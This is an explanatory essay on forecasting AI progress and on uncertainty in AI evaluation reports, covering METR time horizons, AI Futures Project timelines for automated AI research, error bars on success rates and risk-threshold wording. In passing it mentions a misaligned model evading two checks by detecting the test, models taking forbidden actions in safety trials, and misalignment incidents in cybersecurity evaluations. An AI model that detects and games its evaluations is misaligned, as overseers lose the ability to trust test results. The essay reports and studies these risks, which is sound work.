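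Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also takes the logarithm of time horizons, which makes their growth roughly linear. It tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of AI ability, fitting each trend to early data and scoring its predictions up to six months ahead. On three measures, including time horizons, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for "reasoning" models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. On the fourth measure, a single line did best. Forecasters could use such trends as reference forecasts that are harder to beat than persistence. The trends give only point forecasts, but adding the spread of their past errors would turn them into distributions, as it did for the US energy outlook.

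The logarithmic scale still treats each doubling as a comparable step, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this is not true between 2 and 30 minutes. Hours would be the better unit for someone whose gains or losses rise by the same amount with each additional hour.

### Which result should count?

The result of 27 hours is provisional because METR could still report a longer horizon before 31 December. It is also unclear which tasks should settle the forecast. Measurements on METR's earlier task suite are unreliable above 16 hours, so they could show that the horizon had probably passed Cotra's 20% quantile, but not whether it was closer to 24 hours or 100 hours.

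Cotra predicted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24-hour horizons accurately, and that these would be somewhat different in kind. Her forecast was for the longest horizon METR reported, so it should be scored using the new tasks and METR's own method of analysis. The score will then reflect the change in tasks as well as progress. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 68 hours by November. The lower November figure suggests that the new tasks give shorter horizons, that the February estimate was too high, or that progress was slower than the trend.

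Measurement error adds uncertainty. Cotra's mean loss rises from 0.12 doublings to 0.28 if the true horizon is half the reported 27 hours, and to 0.43 if it is twice the reported figure.

In an informal poll in late 2025, 10 to 12 METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would exceed 16 hours, and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. They gave a probability of only about 60% that METR would report a comparable figure at all. If the 27-hour figure stands, the Brier scores for the two average forecasts will be 0.10 and 0.08.

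On 5 March, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her January forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A single surprising measurement, with a very wide confidence interval, had raised her median at least fourfold. She gave no new quantiles, so the revision can't be scored in the same way. If we treat 100 hours as her new median, its loss on the provisional result of 27 hours is 0.94 doublings, far worse than the 0.08 for her January median.

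Yes-or-no questions can also lead to such disputes. In January, Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI would or would not be able to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her review of them five months before the deadline, she began by concluding that AI could now get a paper into a top mathematics journal, contrary to her prediction. On closer inspection, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

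### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

The table covers the forecasts whose outcomes are known. It includes the statistical model only for the two benchmarks with a forecast for the best set-up.

| Forecasts | Questions | Results inside the stated range | Score and reference | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2022 | 4 | 2 of 4 | Coverage only | 3 too low, 1 too high |
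| Hypermind, June 2023 | 2 | 1 of 2 | Coverage only | MMLU far too low |
| Steinhardt, June 2023 | 2 | 2 of 2 | Quantile of the result | 1 too low, 1 too high |
| AI Digest survey, end of 2025 | 5 | 81% of individual 80% intervals | Error of the median; persistence | 4 too low, 1 too high |
| Statistical model, January 2026 | 2 | No intervals for scores | Error of the point forecast | 1 too low, 1 too high |
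| Metaculus, AI questions | 152 | Not reported | Brier score and CRPS; 50% and uniform | Unclear |

The early forecasts support the common view that people underestimate progress in AI, but the later ones barely do. Two of the survey's four low forecasts were only slightly too low. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, but two months into 2026 she concluded that she had been too cautious. Across the first Hypermind round and the survey, seven of nine forecasts were too low. Even if the nine were independent, at least seven would be too low by chance 9% of the time. They were not independent, because a better general-purpose model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

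The evidence on forecast ranges is also mixed. Three of six results fell outside Hypermind's ranges, and its crowd made the same mistake on MMLU two years in a row. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave ranges that were about the right width for benchmarks but much too narrow for revenue. The benchmark ranges may have been better because forecasters had learned from earlier surprises, or because benchmark scores happened to follow their trends in 2025. One year of results isn't enough to tell which. The results so far also don't establish whether experts forecast better than generalists, or whether anyone's 95% quantiles are reliable.

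Raising every new forecast to correct for past underestimation would therefore be premature. Such corrections rarely improved the US energy outlook, even though it had a far longer record.

The direction of an error also depends on how close a score is to its limits. A benchmark score lies between 0% and 100%, just as a wind farm's output lies between zero and full capacity. When the best model scores 7%, as on MATH before Minerva, almost any large surprise has to be a higher score than expected. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88%, the result could fall much further below the forecast than above it. Researchers tend to ask about benchmarks that AI models still mostly fail, so a list of past surprises will contain more underestimates than overestimates even if forecasters are not biased. Symmetric intervals are wrong near either limit, and forecasters could avoid them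 by stating separate quantiles, as wind forecasters learned to do.

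## Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research

Some of the most influential AI forecasts predict when AI will be able to do AI research without people. After that, AI could improve itself and progress might become much faster. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked on a fixed day, but these forecasts predict the date of a single event that may be years away.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, along with most of the assumptions behind them. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from April 2025 that describes how AI might take over AI research during 2027.

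### How the model produces dates

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones. An automated coder (AC) could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would also match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, so the company would no longer need human researchers. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

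*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August forecast, includes a simple version of the calculation for the AC. It starts from coding uplift U, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the model assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((U at AC − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. This requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other values that the update mentions, or that lie between them, give quite different dates:

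| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 20 | October 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

To get a distribution of dates, the forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values for each parameter. A program draws one value for each parameter at random from these distributions, calculates the date, and repeats this many times. The 10% quantile is the date by which 10% of the simulations have reached the milestone, and the other quantiles are defined the same way.

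The full model also includes a feedback loop. In each simulation, growing computing power and better software make AI more capable. More capable AI does more of the coding and later more of the research, which improves the software faster. This loop slows because ideas become harder to find and companies have limited computing power for experiments. Originally, the model set the capability needed for an AC by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Since August 2026 it has combined that method with two others, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue.

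The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster uses their own values, then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

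### Revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

The group changed its headline milestone twice in this period. The first, the superhuman coder, was harder to reach than the AC because it also had to be much faster and cheaper than human programmers.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
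| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 (2027 to 2085) |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The April 2025 interval comes from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which also gives a median of 2033 from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

The December revision came mostly from correcting the model. With median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of these five years to a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. The old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter estimates added about a year each. A distribution from the old model could not include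 the risk that the model was wrong. Lifland had allowed for this risk in April by choosing a later median than his model's, and his very wide interval contained the new date.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again because AI had improved at coding faster than expected. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder (AC) would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. On a simple exponential trend, the second change alone makes the date six months earlier, although it is a judgement about what the milestone requires, not a measurement of progress.

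The August forecast was only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date for the AC. But the forecasters had guessed the parameters for all three, and the update acknowledges that their existing views may have unconsciously biased their guesses.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

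They tried several ways to account for the new estimate. Extending recent trends in various measures gave dates for a SAR from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also filtered the existing model, keeping only the simulations in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, and got a median of February 2027. Filtering is the correct way to update if the model is right, but fewer than one simulation in 25 survived, so the model is at least as likely to be wrong as right. The group has begun to look for the reasons. All its forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027, and they put the probability of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

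Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development, using a deliberately conservative version of the group's model from February.

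Press reports made the revisions look more dramatic than they were. The "2027" in the scenario's title was the forecasters' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median. The group admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Publishing the same quantiles for the same milestone each time would have made this mistake less likely.

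### Grading the early predictions

*AI 2027* also made interim predictions of benchmark scores, revenues and other quantities, which can now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, with more data, the group's estimate was 70–90%.

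The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The review called this a delay of weeks, but the scenario was only about five months old in August, so a month's delay means that progress ran at roughly 83% of the predicted pace.

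In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, full automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the date at mid-2028.

This grading is useful but much looser than a proper score. The scenario attached no probabilities to its intermediate predictions, so nobody can check their calibration. The overall pace ranges from 58% to 84% depending on how the individual results are averaged. The pace for time horizons was 104% measured against a typical run of the April 2025 model, but 66% against the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The group also graded its own work, though it reported these problems openly.

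Even good intermediate predictions are only weak evidence about the final date, since people who expected human-level AI early and people who expected it late did about equally well in the benchmark survey that Epoch AI analysed.

### Scoring a date that has not arrived

A distribution over dates implies a probability that the milestone will happen by each deadline, such as the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. As each deadline passes, its Brier score becomes known. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all deadlines, so part of it can be calculated before the milestone happens. Until then, the Brier score for each past date x is F(x)², where F(x) is the forecast probability that the milestone would have happened by x.

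In April 2025, Lifland gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by 2026. If none arrives by 31 December, his Brier score for that deadline will be about 0.01. Someone who had answered 0% would score 0, the best possible score.

Until the milestone arrives, whoever expected it latest always does best on these partial scores. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance each year and another gives 1%. Under logarithmic scoring, the first scores 0.095 lower than the second in each year without the milestone, but 2.3 higher in the year it happens. It would take 24 years without the milestone to cancel out that gain. A sceptic's lead after two or three years is therefore very weak evidence of better forecasting. The forecast for MATH similarly looked too high until the day before it came due.

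The end of 2027 will be a more serious test. If no TED-AI exists by then, a forecaster who gave 65% will have a Brier score of 0.42 and one who gave 35% will have 0.12. If one does exist, the scores will be reversed. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made forecasts with later deadlines, giving a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

Since August, however, the group has assumed in all its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody can score the forecasts. Such a slowdown is a real possibility, and the group itself is calling for a pause.

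### What the pattern of revisions can reveal

Revisions to a forecast can be checked for coherence before the outcome is known. A coherent forecaster's current probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone gives a 40% chance of an AC before 2030 and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise or lower this, and the higher value would be 60%, then the lower value must be 20%. If they thought 60% and 50% were equally likely, their forecast should already be 55%.

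In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had some private information and expected his next revision to be towards somewhat earlier dates. This can be coherent, because the possible revisions only have to average zero when weighted by their probabilities, even if one direction is more likely. For example, he might have thought that his probability for a given date had an 80% chance of rising from 40% to 45% and a 20% chance of falling to 20%, which averages 40%.

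The rule also applies to probabilities, not medians. If a milestone has a 10% chance of happening in each remaining year, the median date is always between six and seven years away. It therefore becomes a year later with each year the milestone doesn't happen, so a forecaster's date can keep receding without the forecaster making a mistake.

Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, which the AI Futures Project now defines as a TED-AI, are harder to explain in this way. According to the project, his median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. During 2025 it moved later, reaching December 2030 in January 2026, and the three updates since then have all moved it earlier. Over the whole record, the median changed 11 times and reversed direction only twice. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer reversals about 5%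 of the time. Lifland's medians followed a similar pattern.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news and catches up later. Mowshowitz criticizes the November revisions for this, arguing that people should have made many of them months earlier because the companies had been describing their internal progress all along. The evidence is only suggestive, because the earliest medians are rough reconstructions and some later ones reflect corrections to the model.

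In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that a year of new data should reduce the uncertainty in the forecast on average, but that slow progress could easily increase it by spreading the probability over more years.

### Objections to this model

On 21 November, Naam argued that data from inside AI companies contradict such forecasts. The time horizons at 80% success in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

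How fast the gap grows matters more than its size. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant gap of 111 times means that AI reaches a given horizon in real work about two years later. If the gap is widening, horizons are growing more slowly in real work, and the delay keeps increasing. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies is a factor of two or three, and does not find it growing rapidly.

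Naam's objection is strongest against the versions of the model that relied on time horizons. The August version instead gave most weight to coding uplift, and the November forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, so he and the November forecast could both be right if Anthropic is far ahead, a possibility he discusses. He complains that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from METR's report, which makes it hard for outsiders to settle the question.

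Another weakness specific to this model is its sensitivity to the assumed shape of the trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland think time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In December 2025, replacing this assumption with an ordinary exponential delayed Kokotajlo's date for the AC by five years, to 2034. There was not enough data at that point to tell which shape was right. The switch to coding uplift was partly meant to make the forecast depend less on this choice.

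### Can anyone assign such probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more fundamental objection in 2024, when they argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a government can rely on a probability if it comes from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, but neither exists for existential risk from AI, so only personal judgement remains. The argument resembles the one against attaching probabilities to emissions scenarios, and much of it applies to any distribution over the date of an unprecedented event, however good the model. Forecasters of automated AI research have no past cases to draw on, whereas Farmer and Lafond could pool the forecast errors of 53 technologies.

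Surveys support the concern that forecasts based on judgement alone are unstable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of all occupations, although the first would seem to make the second possible. The answers also depended heavily on whether researchers were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

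Defenders of such forecasts reply that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a government can spend €1 billion on preparations that would prevent €10 billion of damage if an AC arrived before 2030. On average, the preparations pay off if the probability of that is above 10%, so a government that refuses to pay is acting as if the probability were lower. Writing down the probability and the reasons for it at least allows others to criticise them.

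They also point out that stated forecasts can be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that he, superforecasters and AI experts had mostly expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Such checks require precise wording. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before anyone could test it, and wished the company had also made intermediate predictions.

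These replies show that probabilities are hard to avoid, but not that any particular figure deserves trust. A record of forecasting benchmarks or revenue is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting a SAR. How much this matters depends on the decision. In the example, Lifland's December 2025 forecast put the probability of an AC before 2030 between 10% and 50%, and Halstead's August forecast put it at 60%. Both justify spending €1 billion on preparations. If the preparations cost €5 billion, the threshold would be 50% and only Halstead's forecast would justify them. The government would then be relying on a kind of precision that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has.

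## What AI evaluation reports say about uncertainty

The AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward in November largely because of one evaluation report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. METR gave no probability for that range. Ranges in evaluation reports can mean very different things, even for a result as simple as the share of test tasks that a model completes.

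### The error bar on a success rate

Suppose a model completes 30 of 40 tasks, or 75%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error measures how far the score typically differs from the model's average over the whole pool. For a success rate p on n tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is

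SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here is 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 62% to 88%. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, along with the number of questions. When he wrote, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

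The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 40 tasks instead came in ten groups of four, each about a different piece of code, a model that misunderstood one piece might fail all four of its tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, the standard error would rise to 10.8 points and the interval would run from 54% to 96%. The 40 tasks would then provide as much information as 16 independent ones. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Anyone planning a test therefore has to consider how many independent sources the tasks come from, which *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) discusses.

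Testers can also run the model several times on each task. How much this helps depends on what they want to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Miller gives an example in which the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. With 40 tasks and K runs of each, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √((1/12 + 1/(6K))/40). For benchmark accuracy, the term 1/12 drops out:

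| Runs per task | Standard error, these 40 tasks | Standard error, all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 4.6 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.6 points |

Repeating the same 40 tasks cannot reduce the standard error for accuracy on similar tasks below 4.6 points. Adding new tasks helps more. Running 80 tasks once each gives a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 6.5 for running 40 tasks twice. Readers cannot interpret an error bar unless the report states whether it refers to benchmark accuracy, which covers only the tasks in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers similar tasks too. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

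Success rates, like time horizons, are easier to compare if both models attempt the same tasks. If a second model completes 26 of the 40 tasks, the first leads by 10 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives this lead a standard error of 10.2 points. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, because the models tend to fail the same tasks, the standard error falls to 7.2 points. The 95% interval for the lead still runs from −4 to +24 points, and it would take about 80 tasks to barely distinguish a lead of this size from zero.

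### Why small tests need a different formula

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many specialised tests are too small for this approximation. The researchers accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but found that with fewer than a few hundred it usually produces error bars that are much too narrow. Miller's own examples include HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions.

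The problem is worst when a model passes or fails almost everything. One alternative, the Wilson interval, includes every true success rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of from the observed score. With 40 independent tasks, the two methods give these 95% intervals:

| Tasks completed | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
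|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62–88% | 60–86% |
| 36 | 81–99% | 77–96% |
| 39 | 93–102% | 87–99.6% |
| 40 | 100–100% | 91–100% |

When a model completes 39 of 40 tasks, the 95% interval from the normal approximation extends above 100%, and when it completes all 40, the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. A model with a true success rate of 95% will complete all 40 tasks 13% of the time, and the normal interval will then miss the true rate. Over many such tests, the normal interval would contain the true rate only 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval.

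This matters most for safety tests, where a developer hopes to see no failures. If a model takes no forbidden action in 40 trials, the normal approximation gives an error bar of zero. But a model that takes a forbidden action 7% of the time still has about a 5% chance of taking none in 40 trials. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, about 95%, would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

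HiBayES, a set of Bayesian methods from the UK AI Security Institute, improves estimates from small tests by using how the tasks are grouped. Suppose the 40 tasks cover five areas with eight tasks each, and the AI model completes all eight in cybersecurity and 22 of the other 32. The cybersecurity tasks alone give an estimated success rate of 100%. A hierarchical model treats the areas as related and estimates from the data how much they differ. If the other areas count as much as ten extra cybersecurity tasks with seven successes, the cybersecurity estimate becomes 15 out of 18, or 83%. The method produces a full probability distribution for each area's success rate, and these estimates are less erratic than ones based on eight tasks alone.

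*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this kind of partial pooling across five laboratory tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The researchers chose between pooled and separate models by comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

However, better formulas do not make the test tasks representative. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neither Miller's method nor HiBayES models the mix of tasks that a system will be given in use. Both implicitly assume that the test has the same mix.

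### What METR's range covers

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how many other sources of uncertainty a report can have. Its staff worked with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees between August and October 2026. Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what the various ranges mean:

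| Quantity | Estimate | Range | What the range reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% confidence interval) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| The same, under other assumptions | Varies | 1.1–2.9 | Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3–3 | METR's judgement, including evidence that Anthropic redacted |
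| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | None | METR's subjective estimate |

The confidence interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and some gave estimates well below 1.5. As with time horizons, the analyst's choices can affect the estimate more than the error the interval measures.

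The estimate also depends on the comparison group. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR considered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated or that other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks. A forum user had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the points quite well (dprkay, *dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

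METR's overall range is rightly wider than its confidence interval, but the phrase "would not be surprised" doesn't specify a probability. People are rarely surprised by an event with a 20% chance, and some would not be surprised by one with a 5% chance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) restated the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", which many readers will take to mean a 95% interval. Lifland and colleagues kept closer to METR's wording.

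The difference is large. If METR's beliefs are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, with 1.3 and 3 at the ends of a central interval, they imply these probabilities:

| If the range is | Chance that the pace is above 2.5 times | Chance that it is above 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% interval | 35% | 25% |
| An 80% interval | 23% | 10% |
| A 95% interval | 13% | 2.5% |

Someone planning for very fast progress would therefore put the chance of a pace above 3 times at either one in four or one in forty, depending on how they read one phrase. Members of the METR team also disagreed with each other. Each could have written down 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and METR could have published the individual answers as well as the average.

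This range would be hard to check even if it came with a probability, because it describes the pace over the past year, which nobody can observe directly. That makes it closer to a confidence interval than to a forecast. METR could revisit it in a year, when more models and perhaps some of the redacted evidence are public, but the result would be another estimate. It is easier to test a claim about a trend by checking its predictions, as Epoch AI did with its competing trends.

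### How reports word threshold judgements

AI companies set thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny, and their reports have to state whether a model has crossed one. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judges that the model falls short of the next threshold, functionally replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons, but adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". In the same summary, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change in rating doesn't show how much Anthropic revised its view.

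Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more detailed vocabulary. It describes undetected severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Such words need a numerical scale because institutions use them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10% and "unlikely" for those of at most 33%, while US intelligence agencies use the same terms for 5–20% and 20–45%.

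Numbers would also make it easier to see how the narrower claims combine. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 9% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, for example because the model detects the test, both miss it 30% of the time and the second check adds nothing.

Outside testers use similar language. In its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR made these observations on 23 September, before it finished the larger assessment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It had run only a few tests of its own. Chance errors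 in individual scores largely average out across that many benchmarks. The main uncertainty, which error bars on the scores don't capture, is whether good benchmark scores imply the ability to replace researchers.

A report may also not explain how a result relates to the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%, and it should be wider if members of the same team influenced one another's answers. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but asked what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without a stated cut-off, readers cannot tell whether a share of 57% would lead to a different conclusion than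 a share of 93%.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, previous METR research had shown that people answering similar surveys are poorly calibrated, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

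The threshold that mattered most in the November debate was Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

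An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but if the uncertainty is even moderately wide, the probability of having crossed it is close to 50%. METR's own range also implies a probability close to 50%, because 2 is near the middle of the range whichever interval it represents. Moving the estimate from 1.97 to 2.03 changes a yes-or-no verdict but hardly changes the probability. The published verdicts differed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic's filing to go public stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded that it already had.

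Part of this disagreement may be about definitions. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower than the fastest sustained rate, which Anthropic's definition uses. The disagreement could also be small. If Anthropic put the chance of having crossed its threshold at 45% and METR put it at 55%, their published wording would be much the same.

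### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft guidance mainly concerns test scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST invited comments on it until March 2026. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising a result beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

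NIST's second document, on statistical models, recommends that evaluators state their assumptions and specify which kind of accuracy they are measuring. It demonstrates mixed models, which are related to the UK institute's method, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, but they often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which would matter to a user who needs the same answer every time. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tests, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently than questions about logical validity.

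The guidance is voluntary. Following it would make benchmark scores much easier to interpret, but readers would still not know how likely a model is to have crossed a risk threshold or to cross one soon.

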